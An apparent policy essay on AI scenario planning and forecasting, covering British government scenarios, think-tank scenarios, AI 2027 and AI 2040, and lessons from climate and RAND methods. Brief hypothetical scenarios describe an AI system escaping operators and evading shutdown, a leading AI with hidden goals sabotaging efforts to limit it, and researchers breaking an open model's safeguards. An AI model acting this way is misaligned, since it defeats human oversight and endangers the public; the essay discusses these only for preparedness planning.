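| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

### The response team in five futures

Suppose officials stress-test the response team against each scenario and look for changes that would help in several of them. The team starts recruiting at the end of 2026 and is ready at the end of 2029.

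In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and good data. AI-enabled attacks are common, but defenders generally keep pace by using AI to find and fix weaknesses. A market crash in 2028 reduces credit and investment. The team is ready in time but has little to do, possibly just as ministers are looking for savings. The team would be easier to justify if it also handled ordinary cyberattacks.

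AI is no more capable in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones. States and criminals use AI to run hacking campaigns that last weeks and disrupt critical infrastructure. Occasionally an AI system escapes its operators, gathers resources and evades shutdown. The team's plan fails here if it relies on asking an AI company to cut off the attacker, because the attacker can run the model on their own machines. A team that can help only one hospital at a time is also too small.

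In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of a remote employee's tasks, and the economy booms. Defensive AI stops most large attacks, but developers and governments made enough progress on safety only after dangerous incidents. The team may therefore be ready just after the period when hospitals needed it most. Many workers can no longer do their jobs when AI fails, so the rehearsals should include a hospital that has lost its AI tools.

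In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI is equally capable, but companies use it to replace staff. Unemployment reaches recession levels and tax revenue falls, which threatens the team's budget. AI runs inside payment systems and other critical infrastructure, so a successful attack can do more damage. Two American companies supply most of the leading AI, and the team could lose access to its tools in a diplomatic dispute. Recruitment may be hard despite high unemployment, because employers still compete for experienced specialists.

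In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029, so the team may be up to a year late. The leading system has hidden goals, controls critical systems and sabotages attempts to limit it. A human team can't match such an attacker, and defensive tools built on the same system might help the attacker. It would still help if hospitals could treat patients with their networks switched off.

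That preparation is useful in all five scenarios, while the team's budget, size and tools each cause problems in at least one. The test also shows that the need for the team doesn't rise steadily with AI capability. Security is worst in Take-Off and second worst in Open Frontier, where progress has slowed. If a government disbanded the team because AI was improving more slowly, that would be a serious mistake in one of the two slow scenarios.

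The five scenarios also leave gaps. Take-Off is the only one with the most capable AI, and it also has the worst security. If a plan fails in that scenario, officials can't tell whether it failed because the AI was so capable or because people lost control of it. The first set had a scenario with capability at 5 and safety at 4, but the Office lowered the safety score to 1 when it merged that scenario with another.

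The capability scale has also changed. Open Frontier is based on an earlier scenario that scored 3 for capability, which the Office lowered to 1 to represent a slowdown. Even a score of 1 now means AI substantially more capable than that of 2026. A department that tested a policy against the first set of scenarios should therefore test it again.

Britain's health department has adapted the new scenarios, but it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it assumed AI would be advanced and wanted to know how the health system should use it. That choice is reasonable for planning medical services, but it would be a poor one for hospital security because it omits the scenario in which attackers can download highly capable models. The department's case study describes how it built its scenarios and checked them in interviews, but doesn't mention any plan that it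 changed as a result.

### Ten endings from nine questions

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, applied a similar method on a larger scale for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They narrowed 25 factors to nine that were reasonably independent of each other, and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For instance, automated AI research counts as achieved when AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast.

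Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty experts, none directly affiliated with industry, then reviewed drafts. The team considered attaching likelihoods but decided against it.

Discarding scenarios can affect which policies planners favour. The team left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. It did not think the omitted futures were unlikely. A planner who tests a ban on open models against the remaining scenarios will see the harm the ban might prevent, but much less of the useful work it would stop.

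The team also ruled out an AI arms race without automated AI research, because it doubted that governments would treat AI as a national security priority without that automation. The British officials included a similar scenario, Open Frontier, in which states fight through cyberattacks even though AI does not fully automate its own research. Two competent teams therefore disagreed about what is plausible, and a planner who uses only one team's scenarios will not notice the disagreement.

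The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. In Plateau, AI progress slows and the leading company bets on one enormous training run in 2027. In the first ending, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and society has time to adapt to useful but limited tools.

In the second ending, the run succeeds. Four months later, a rival releases a comparable open model with safeguards against misuse. By December 2027, a group of researchers has broken the safeguards. Hackers use the model to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments, and small organisations suffer most.

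The response team would be almost two years late for these attacks. The two endings are also identical until mid-2027, so a government that waited to see which was coming would have only a few months to prepare. Readers can miss this when scenarios differ from the outset, because they may assume they will recognise early which one is happening.

The Centre also gave yearly figures for its scenarios, which readers can compare with actual results. It put the best score at the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research, at about 1.2 in Take-off and no more than about 1 in Plateau. Epoch AI reported a score of 1.13, which is closer to the Take-off figure, although the two organisations may have calculated the score differently.

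Agreement between scenario sets is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sets share contributors. The Centre consulted experts including Kokotajlo, Lifland and two people who also advised on the British update.

### Testing a plan with one detailed story

In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommended using scenarios to test policies. Anyone proposing a policy should write one plausible scenario in which it improves the world, asking at every step what happens next and whether each government or company is acting in its own interest. If nobody can write such a scenario, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

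The group found a flaw in its own plan this way. In its draft, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had an AI that could program better than the best humans. When the group reached this point, it realised that a robust agreement would be much harder if the two countries could not check on each other, and that much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. It added a crash programme to develop that technology, and this also changed which policies the group now considers most urgent.

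A short proposal for "a verified pause" contains no sequence of events, which makes it easy to miss the lead time a pause requires. Writing the pause out as a story makes the lead time visible, because inspectors need their equipment on the day the agreement begins, so somebody must have started developing it well before.

Other proposals fail for different reasons. Many people suggest retraining workers for AI, as governments have after earlier waves of automation. In a scenario where AI can do all office work, they have to say which jobs the retrained workers will take and how long it will be before AI can do those too. Someone who wants America to "beat China" to AGI has to say what America would do with a one-year lead.

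Smaller policies need a less demanding test, since nobody expects a liability law, for example, to solve every problem with AI. The group suggests looking for a scenario in which the law makes a difference, then asking how far that scenario departs from what its writer would normally expect. If the law helps only in a very contrived scenario, it may not deserve much political effort.

AI Futures Project published the finished plan in 2026 as *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, although companies racing at full speed would have built it in 2030. After the 2028 election, the American president can race ahead (Plan D), slow down by a few months (Plan C), or slow down and also hold China back through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes (Plan B). The president can also make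 a deal with China, either to stop development (Plan S) or to continue cautiously under shared supervision (Plan A).

Under Plan A, the recommended option, new AI research and training would take place in data centres where foreign inspectors could see everything, and the results would be public. Data centres used only to answer customers' questions would stay private, but the connections between their chips would be slow so that nobody could easily train new models there.

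The details show a danger that would be easy to miss in a slogan such as "slow down together". The world keeps building data centres during the deal, so it might have 100 times as much computing power if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that ten times the computing power might make AI research about three times as fast. On that estimate, 100 times the computing power would make it roughly ten times as fast (3 × 3 ≈ 10), and a step from automated research to superintelligence that would otherwise take a year would take about five weeks. The authors therefore want each side to be able to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails.

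Writing a detailed story did not reveal every problem. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret writing one in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China, because strong domestic rules could make the deal easier to reach. The story also assumes that governments take the authors' advice, so it can help readers judge whether Plan A would work once adopted, but is much less useful for judging whether governments would adopt it.

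The story's dates are also a problem. Its president chooses a plan after the 2028 election, but three months after the interview, Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027. If they are right, the president chooses at least a year after the event that makes the choice urgent. The group has said it wants to write scenarios with different dates because its forecasts are uncertain. That uncertainty is a good reason for a planner not to rely on any single scenario.

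The AI Futures Project acknowledges other drawbacks of the method. Readers can't tell which details the authors are sure of, and may argue about trivial ones. Authors can become more confident without resolving their confusion. They may also overestimate the chance of the future they describe because they can now imagine it easily.

### How scenarios affect judgement

Experiments give good support to that last worry. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference about events in the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations.

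The forecasters should have rated the invasion and suspension together as no more likely than the suspension alone, because relations might also break down for some other reason. But their average estimate was 0.47% for the two together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the study in 1983, called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving it a cause, and a detailed AI scenario can have the same effect because it gives causes for many of the events it describes.

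Philip Tetlock found that sets of scenarios can mislead people as well. In one experiment in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked experts about the future of Canada, including whether it would break up. After working through specific ways each outcome could happen, they gave higher probabilities to mutually exclusive outcomes, and the totals came to well over 100%. The exercise most affected open-minded experts, who had been the better forecasters in his research. Experts with one big theory of the world mostly dismissed the scenarios that contradicted it.

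Experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993 are more encouraging. He asked business students for ranges they were confident would contain the true value of an uncertain quantity, and compared their ranges with and without scenarios. People usually make such ranges too narrow. Scenarios generally made them wider, though scenarios that seemed too extreme could make them narrower.

Tetlock's and Schoemaker's results probably have the same cause. People who have pictured both an early and a late arrival of AGI find each easier to believe. If a planner asks them for a range of dates, they will widen it at both ends. If the planner asks for the probability of each scenario separately, they will raise both numbers, and the total may exceed 100%. Planners can avoid much of this inflation by requiring the probabilities to add up to 100%.

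Whether a person benefits from widening their range depends on how wide it already is. The Hypermind forecasters would have benefited, because their 90% intervals missed the 2022 results on both MATH and MMLU. In March 2026, Kokotajlo's range for when AGI would arrive already covered more than two decades, so he might gain little from another scenario.

Later studies looked more closely at how scenarios affect decisions. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) reported that, in an experiment with 252 participants, scenario planning made people less sensitive to how a choice was worded. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied transport specialists judging long-term investments. Using scenarios did not reliably raise or lower the specialists' confidence. They thought better of an investment if it did well in the scenario they had used and worse if it did badly, and they came to prefer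 flexible investments.

The preference for flexibility helps a government that doesn't know what kind of attack to expect. But if specialists adjust their views to the scenario in front of them, whoever chooses the scenarios has a lot of influence over the decision. This makes it more troubling that the Centre for Future Generations left out a scenario with open models but no large-scale misuse.

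### Evidence of better preparation

None of these experiments concerned AI. They measured people's confidence, probability estimates and preferences, but not whether people coped better when something went wrong. A scenario exercise can give a minister a much better understanding of AI risk without leading to practical preparations, such as backups for hospital networks.

René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018) came closer to measuring results. In 2008, they assessed how well 83 large companies' methods for studying the future matched their needs, then checked the companies' performance seven years later. The best-prepared companies were 33% more profitable than the average. But scenarios were only one of the methods, and well-run companies may plan more and also earn more for other reasons.

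In the late 1990s the US Coast Guard worked through several possible futures, including one with frequent terrorist attacks on American soil. Peter Scoblic, who studied the exercise, argues that it helped the service adapt after 11 September 2001. This is evidence about preparation for a real emergency, but as with the Shell story, there is no identical organisation that skipped the exercise to compare against. Organisations whose scenarios proved useless also have less reason to publicise them.

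One study, *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026), tests preparations for AI, though only by examining 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia. Poudyal wrote 15 scenarios in which AI first helps a person, then acts for them, and finally acts largely on its own. In one series, AI helps a student draft an essay, then produces the assignment, and eventually completes a whole semester's work. For each university and scenario, Poudyal checked whether the documents specified who should decide what to do, by what criteria and procedure, and with what safeguards.

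| What the AI does | Cases with a complete procedure |
|---|---|
| Helps a person | 16 of 25 |
| Acts for a person, who checks the result | 4 of 25 |
| Acts largely on its own | 0 of 25 |

The universities had usually named someone responsible, but in 50 of the 75 cases the documents named a role only in general terms, without sufficient criteria or procedures for making the decision. The government response team's plans could easily have the same defect. A plan may say that "the relevant authority" will disconnect a hospital under attack, and staff may discover only during the attack that nobody knows who that authority is or how much danger to patients justifies disconnecting the hospital.

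Poudyal coded every case himself, using strict rules that failed a case if a single element was missing. A university might also handle a new problem well without any written procedure. His study shows that scenarios can reveal gaps in a plan, but it does not show that the universities later closed those gaps or that closing them would have helped.

The government could run a better test by randomly assigning half its hospitals to spend a day on AI scenarios and the other half to spend a day on ordinary emergency planning. Some months later, it would stage the same simulated attack at every hospital. Assessors who did not know which training each hospital had received would measure how long it took to restore safe care. The attack should differ from anything in the scenarios, so that the first group could not just repeat what it had rehearsed.

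## Should scenarios carry probabilities?

A hospital that can spare one day for AI scenarios will rehearse one or two of them, and must choose which. The British set has no estimates of likelihood to guide that choice, because the Government Office for Science left them out of scope. The Office considers the future of AI deeply uncertain, and thinks more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty.

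Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, describe the disagreement behind this decision. Scenario planners think there are so many possible futures that people can judge only whether each one is plausible, while forecasters think they can estimate the odds.

### RAND's case against numbers

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". They recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and are hard to deal with, especially those that nobody has prepared for. They want agencies to plan thoroughly for the early arrival of AGI even if it seems unlikely, as they would for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001.

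One of their reasons is that the numbers are unreliable. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, and there is no evidence on whose forecasts deserve more weight. AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, and superforecasters lack expertise in AI. Readers who disagree with a model's estimate of the brain's computing power also have little reason to accept the AGI date derived from it.

More data may not end the disagreement. People who have similar training, work in the same organisation and see the same evidence still reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may resemble a young science whose researchers haven't yet agreed on what counts as evidence. They expect experts to keep disagreeing until AGI arrives or plainly fails to arrive, so a government that waits for agreement will not prepare in time.

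Even an accurate probability may not help planners decide what to do. A minister who hears that there is a 20% chance of a major AI attack on hospitals still doesn't know whether a response team would cut it to 5% or leave it at 20%. Probabilities can also lead planners to focus on the future that looks most likely, which is often the most comfortable one. Preparing for a harder future tends to produce capabilities that also help in easier ones, such as hospitals' ability to treat patients while their networks are off.

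Sarma and colleagues object to planning around a precise probability or date for AGI. They still think trends in computing power and investment help predict the near future, and they want forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away.

Their military comparison has limits. A contingency plan for Taiwan mostly covers how to use ships and troops that the United States already has. Writing it takes only some staff officers' time, so nobody needs to know the odds first. The government with hospitals to protect, however, has no team yet and can't afford a different one for every scenario. Deciding which scenarios are plausible also involves judging probability. British officials discarded the combinations they found implausible, which amounts to giving them a probability close to zero.

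### A risk register with cut-offs

Britain also has a system that requires likelihoods, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* describes it as a classified assessment of risks that could cause a national emergency. Officials set out a reasonable worst case for each risk and rate its impact and likelihood, according to the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023).

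Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the NSRA excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any that officials rate below a 1-in-100,000 chance per year. Suppose officials correctly foresee that AI will be able to attack hospitals on its own from the start of 2030. The risk cannot enter the assessment until the start of 2028, so if work on a response team begins only then and takes three years, the team will be ready a year late.

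The likelihood floor should do less harm. Ord's March forecast gives transformative AI about a 3.5% chance of arriving each year, so even if its arrival had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a national emergency, the risk would be above the floor. But somebody has to be willing to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. According to Mengesha and colleagues, official reviews concede that likelihood-based assessment fails for this class of risk.

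These faults come mainly from the cut-offs. With a ten-year horizon, the same system could have warned the hospitals in time. The pandemic provides a better argument against the NSRA's approach. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but officials' plans for it did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. The high rating had led them to prepare for one kind of pandemic, and the details of that scenario turned out to matter more than its rank.

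### The weights that nobody declares

The first argument for attaching probabilities to scenarios is that budgets are limited. The Tony Blair Institute's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* observes that they can never match the whole range of risks, so governments have to set priorities. Planners have to make those choices even if they don't state any probabilities. In 1973, Henry Kissinger described policymaking as "making complicated bets about the future" and, according to Lawfare, wished somebody would give him the odds.

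Suppose the government can afford only one of two measures. Measure A is an emergency contract with private security firms, which starts quickly, runs for two years and helps only if AI progress is fast. Measure B is a ten-year programme to train hospital security engineers, which helps only if progress is slow. They cost the same, and whichever suits the actual pace of progress will prevent £100 million of damage. Officials test both against four scenarios.

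| Scenarios in the set | A helps in | B helps in | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fast, one slow | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | A |
| One fast, three slow | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | B |

The facts about AI are the same in both rows. The first set may contain three fast scenarios because its writers thought of three ways for fast progress to go wrong, but a planner who counts scenarios is treating fast progress as 75% likely. If the real probability is 30%, A prevents £30 million of damage on average and B prevents £70 million, so counting scenarios costs the government an expected £40 million.

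The planner could avoid counting scenarios and choose the measure with the better worst case. Extra copies of a scenario would then make no difference. But A does nothing in a slow future and B does nothing in a fast one, so their worst cases are equally bad and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. The result also depends heavily on which scenarios the writers include. If they drop the slow one, A has the better worst case.

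Real scenario sets have had this problem. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency drew up a list of emergency capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of these were about terrorism, and the other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic. The list therefore leaned toward what the country would need after a terrorist attack, although hurricanes strike the United States far more often. The mix of scenarios had the same effect as a judgement that terrorism made up 80% of the danger, even though nobody had to make that judgement.

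The British AI scenarios can be read the same way. The Government Office for Science says that commercial and security pressures drive rapid and extensive adoption of AI "in most futures". Its experts chose the scenarios for variety, so "most" is a count of scenarios and not an estimate of how likely such adoption is. If officials weight the five scenarios equally, Take-Off gets 20%, although Kokotajlo's forecast in March was about a 50% chance of AI at a similar level by 2030. The health department dropped the two slow scenarios, which would raise Take-Off's equal weight from a fifth to a third without any new evidence about AI.

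Mengesha and colleagues want to avoid weights, but their method gives every scenario the same weight, however likely it is. For each of four kinds of AI crisis, they write a scenario for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone caused the crisis on purpose. They then rank government capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each would help. They also admit that their scenarios resemble Take-Off more than Slow Burn. But they declare the features in advance, so a critic can see where the weights come from and replace them, which was much harder with the terrorism list.

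### What would the probability be of?

Even a planner who wants probabilities can't simply assign one to each British scenario. The Government Office for Science says the real future will combine elements of all five and could move from one to another. If AI progress slows until 2028 and then takes off, nobody could say which scenario came true, so nobody could score a forecast of "Open Frontier".

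In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo calls the chance of AI 2027 happening exactly as written "extremely small". That would be true of any scenario with as many details, so this probability doesn't help a planner choose between detailed scenarios.

Probabilities work better for groups of futures that don't overlap and leave nothing out. In an example from Forethought, Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term. AI as good as top experts has a 28% chance of arriving in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A planner could write a scenario for each period and know roughly how much weight it deserves. Even the most likely term has only about a one-in-three chance, so a plan based on that term alone would probably be wrong.

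The government could do the same with the uncertainty that matters most for hospitals. It might ask whether, at the end of 2029, the best AI that anyone can download will be able to break into a typical hospital network without human help. Once officials have defined the test, every possible future counts as either a yes or a no, and they can write a story for each answer to use in rehearsals.

### Climate science had this argument first

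In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions. It refused to call any of them the most likely or to attach probabilities. The Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001). He argued that policymakers needed to know how likely severe warming was, and that people who knew less would guess if the experts who had built the scenarios did not give probabilities.

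Two of those experts, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied in July. They argued that probability suits natural systems, which scientists can observe repeatedly, but that future emissions depend on what people choose to do. Population, technology and policy also affect each other, so nobody can estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them. They feared that Schneider's approach would replace acknowledged uncertainty with expert opinion that only looked precise.

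Schneider's prediction came true within about two weeks. In *Science*, Wigley and Sarah Raper (2001) set out to estimate the probability of different amounts of warming by 2100. They quoted the IPCC's statement that no scenario was the most likely, and therefore assumed that all 35 scenarios they could use were equally likely. But the IPCC's full set of 40 had 17 scenarios in its family of fast economic growth and only six in a family of slower, more divided development. Weighting all 40 equally would make the first family almost three times as likely as the second, merely because modelling teams had written more versions of it.

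The IPCC's own *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) later described an analysis of a strict limit on carbon dioxide whose conclusion applied to "more than half" of the emission scenarios. A reader could easily take this to mean that the conclusion is probably true.

A later dispute concerned RCP8.5, the highest of four emission paths that climate modellers adopted around 2011. It assumed that coal use would grow roughly fivefold by the end of the century. The path had no official probability, but many researchers called it "business as usual", which sounds like a forecast. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this label was misleading because such growth in coal had become increasingly implausible. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that RCP8.5 had matched total emissions since 2005 to within 1% and was still useful for planning up to the middle of the century.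 The IPCC said in 2021 that the likelihood of such high-emission scenarios was low.

Both sides were partly right, because emission paths differ little in their early years, so a good match in 2020 is weak evidence about 2100. An engineer could reasonably use RCP8.5 to test whether a sea wall would survive a very bad case, but an economist who used it to estimate the damage to expect from climate change would probably get too high a figure. Calling the scenario "business as usual" obscured the fact that it suited the first purpose better than the second.

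Probabilities entered climate policy despite the refusal to give them. Wigley gave the scenarios equal probabilities, and researchers who used RCP8.5 as the baseline treated it as close to certain. Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection still holds, though. If the IPCC's experts had agreed on probabilities in 2000, these might have been badly wrong about coal, and planners might have trusted them more than Wigley's, which were obviously a stopgap.

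### How AI 2027 became a date

AI 2027 is the closest thing AI has to the climate scenario RCP8.5. Lifland told AXRP that the group wrote it because it knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through. Twelve days after publication, in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), Kokotajlo called it one of many possible futures. It was the one that seemed most likely to the group, but he expected reality to differ from it in many ways. Lifland said in the same interview that vastly superhuman AI could come in three or five years, or perhaps ten or twenty. With unlimited time, the group would have written a spread of futures, but it had the resources for only two endings.

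When AI 2027 was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year (their mode). Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's, for AI at the level of top experts, was 2031. So both thought the milestone would more likely than not come after 2027.

The scenario spread far beyond people who read forecasts closely. Its authors counted almost a million visitors to the website within weeks. Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it, and he worried that China would carry on if America paused its AI work. This suggests that a politician may be more interested in the rivalry a scenario describes than in its date. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that some people read the story as a statement of what would happen, though he thought most did not.

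The date led to misreporting when the forecasts changed. The AI Futures Project records that the Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The group's January 2026 correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, explains that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the mode of the group's old forecast with the results of a new model that used median settings. The newspapers had also credited Kokotajlo with the model's default dates, which came from Lifland's settings.

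This mistake can lead a newspaper to report a delay when the forecaster hasn't changed his mind. The peak of Kokotajlo's March distribution came two years before its median, so a newspaper that quoted the peak one month and the median the next would report a two-year delay. The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. Sarma and colleagues cite the correction but still describe Kokotajlo as having moved from about 2027 to about 2030. His median at publication was already 2028, so they overstate the change since then by a year.

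Ord warns that when a named year passes quietly, people may dismiss the whole community that takes AI risk seriously, not just the forecasters who named the year. This would do the most harm if AI arrived late, because the people who know most about the subject would have lost their influence by then. Kokotajlo expects 2027 to be "a mess", with critics picking out whatever the scenario got wrong. However, in November the group again forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the year may not pass quietly. A minister who relaxed after the January headlines would have had to reverse course within ten months.

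AI 2027 was published with a supplement that gave probabilities, but many readers remembered only the title. Probabilities in a supplement were evidently not enough to prevent the confusion. More scenarios with other dates might have worked better, since readers are unlikely to mistake five dates for one prediction. The group held a contest to collect some, but it received only about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo said most of them were poor.

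### Early signs that forecasters can score

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), by two veterans of the dispute, proposes combining scenarios with probability forecasts. Planners would imagine several futures and work out the early signs of each. Forecasters would estimate the chance of these signs and update their estimates regularly. The scenarios would help forecasters identify questions worth asking, and planners would use the answers to judge which future is becoming more likely. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports the hope that this would help governments prioritise their preparations.

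Suppose the government thinks there is a 20% chance that by 2030 free AI models will be nearly as good as the best private ones, as in Open Frontier. It chooses as an early sign that a free model scores within five points of the leader on Epoch AI's index in December 2027. It judges the sign 80% likely if the world is heading for that future and 30% likely if it isn't. If the sign appears, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the free-model future to

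(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%.

If the sign doesn't appear, the probability falls to about 7%.

The government can also revise its probabilities before December 2027. Its figures imply a 40% chance of seeing the sign. If a forecasting platform with a good record puts that chance at 55%, the government has to change at least one of its judgements. If it changes only the probability of the free-model future, it must raise it from 20% to 50%, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. That increase would be a good reason to enlarge the response team now.

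The objections to scenario probabilities also apply to this method. The government needed a starting figure of 20%, and nobody can score its judgement that the sign was 80% likely on one path and 30% on the other. Only the forecast of the sign will have a clear result within a year or two. The sign may also come too late, as it would in the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, whose two endings diverge only months before the attacks. Early signs are most useful for measures with short lead times, such as the emergency contract.

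RAND has since developed this approach, although its AGI report is wary of precise forecasts. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes a five-step method from the RAND Forecasting Initiative and Metaculus, and cites Scoblic and Tetlock. The method turns the forces that are most uncertain and matter most to a policy into forecasting questions. The teams have applied it to the question of how AI will change now that companies sell AI agents as desktop products. Good Judgment, which Tetlock co-founded, uses the 2020 article in *A Better Crystal Ball* to promote its forecasts and a monitoring tool. Commercial interest doesn't make the method wrong, but nobody has yet published a trial showing that governments prepare better when they use it.

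### Conditions and rough ranges

Schneider later partly answered Grübler and Nakicenovic in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (Schneider and Mastrandrea, 2005). He and Mastrandrea calculated the chance of dangerous warming on each path of greenhouse gases, but assigned no probabilities to the paths themselves, which depend on human choice. A minister could then see what difference the choice would make, which is what Sarma and colleagues want from AI forecasts.

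Forecasts can be conditional on human choices, without giving probabilities for them, when the choices are the planner's own. A government doesn't need to estimate the probability that it will fund its own response team. But Britain doesn't control American AI companies, so it needs some estimate of what they will do. Climate scientists also had decades of physics to help them forecast the effects of each choice. For AI, the technical questions are almost as uncertain as the human ones, so conditional forecasts narrow the disagreement less than they did for the climate.

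Planners who distrust precise figures can use broad ranges instead. In the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, each band on the likelihood scale is ten times as likely as the one below. Experts who disagree about whether a risk is 1 in 500 or 1 in 1,000 can still agree on the band. But these bands suit rare disasters better than AI. A band from 10% to 100% would include both Ord's 20% for the next five years and the November forecasts' 35–65% before 2028, so it would be almost useless to ministers. For AI, planners need narrower bands in the upper part of the scale, perhaps with divisions at 10%, 30% and 60%.

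Rough ranges can also discard useful information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to the broad categories that intelligence analysts use, such as "likely" and "very unlikely". The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained information. But these forecasters were answering questions that mostly resolved within months, and they received regular scores. Nobody has shown that the difference between 40% and 45% carries information in a forecast of AGI.

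The government could therefore ask for precise probabilities for early signs and accept a range for outcomes by 2030. It should publish the range before anyone writes the scenarios. Otherwise an official who thinks fast progress is unlikely could express that view by writing three scenarios of slow progress, and nobody could check the probability behind it.

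## How can planners prepare for early and late arrival at once?

Suppose the government asks for such a range and gets a 15–45% chance that AI able to attack hospitals on its own will arrive by the end of 2029. Ministers still have to decide what to pay for. If they build the response team in a hurry and the AI arrives late, they will have overpaid for people with little to do, but if they build it slowly and the AI arrives early, the hospitals will have no help. They could commission a better forecast, but they could also look for a plan they would not much regret in either case.

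### Testing plans before forecasting

In April 1982 a British task force set off on the long voyage to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. Sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues in combat modelling to use their computer simulations to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight rather than predictions, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth.

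To address this problem, RAND later developed a method called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts normally agree on the most likely future and then choose a plan that suits it. In robust decision making, they start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails. Even a model that predicts badly can help them find those futures.

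The method has four steps. Officials and the people affected first agree on their goals, the available plans and the main uncertainties. Analysts then run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time. Next they search the results statistically for the conditions that separate failures from successes. Finally, officials decide whether fixing a weakness is worth the trade-offs, and analysts test any revised plan in the same way.

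The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, used the method on its 2005 long-range plan, which didn't account for climate change. RAND tested the plan against 200 sets of assumptions about the years to 2030. It counted the plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate, which happened in about 120 cases. But the plan was vulnerable only when rainfall fell by at least 10%, noticeably less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

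The agency could keep its first steps, check the gap between supply and demand every five years, and act if the gap passed a set limit. These checks and corrections alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency also chose to make some early investment in recycling and storage, which cut them to 25. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from agreeing in advance to check and correct the plan.

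AI safety planners can't copy this directly. Water shortages usually build up slowly enough for a check every five years, while AI could go from harmless to dangerous between two checks. Hydrologists also understand rivers far better than anyone understands how AI attacks will develop. The fall from 120 failures to 25 occurred in a model, so it does not prove that the agency's customers will be better off in 2030.

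The method also uses forecasts more than its slogans suggest. In 2007 the US Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would otherwise give uninsured property owners nothing after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption and 16 others. It found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero. Congress renewed the guarantee.

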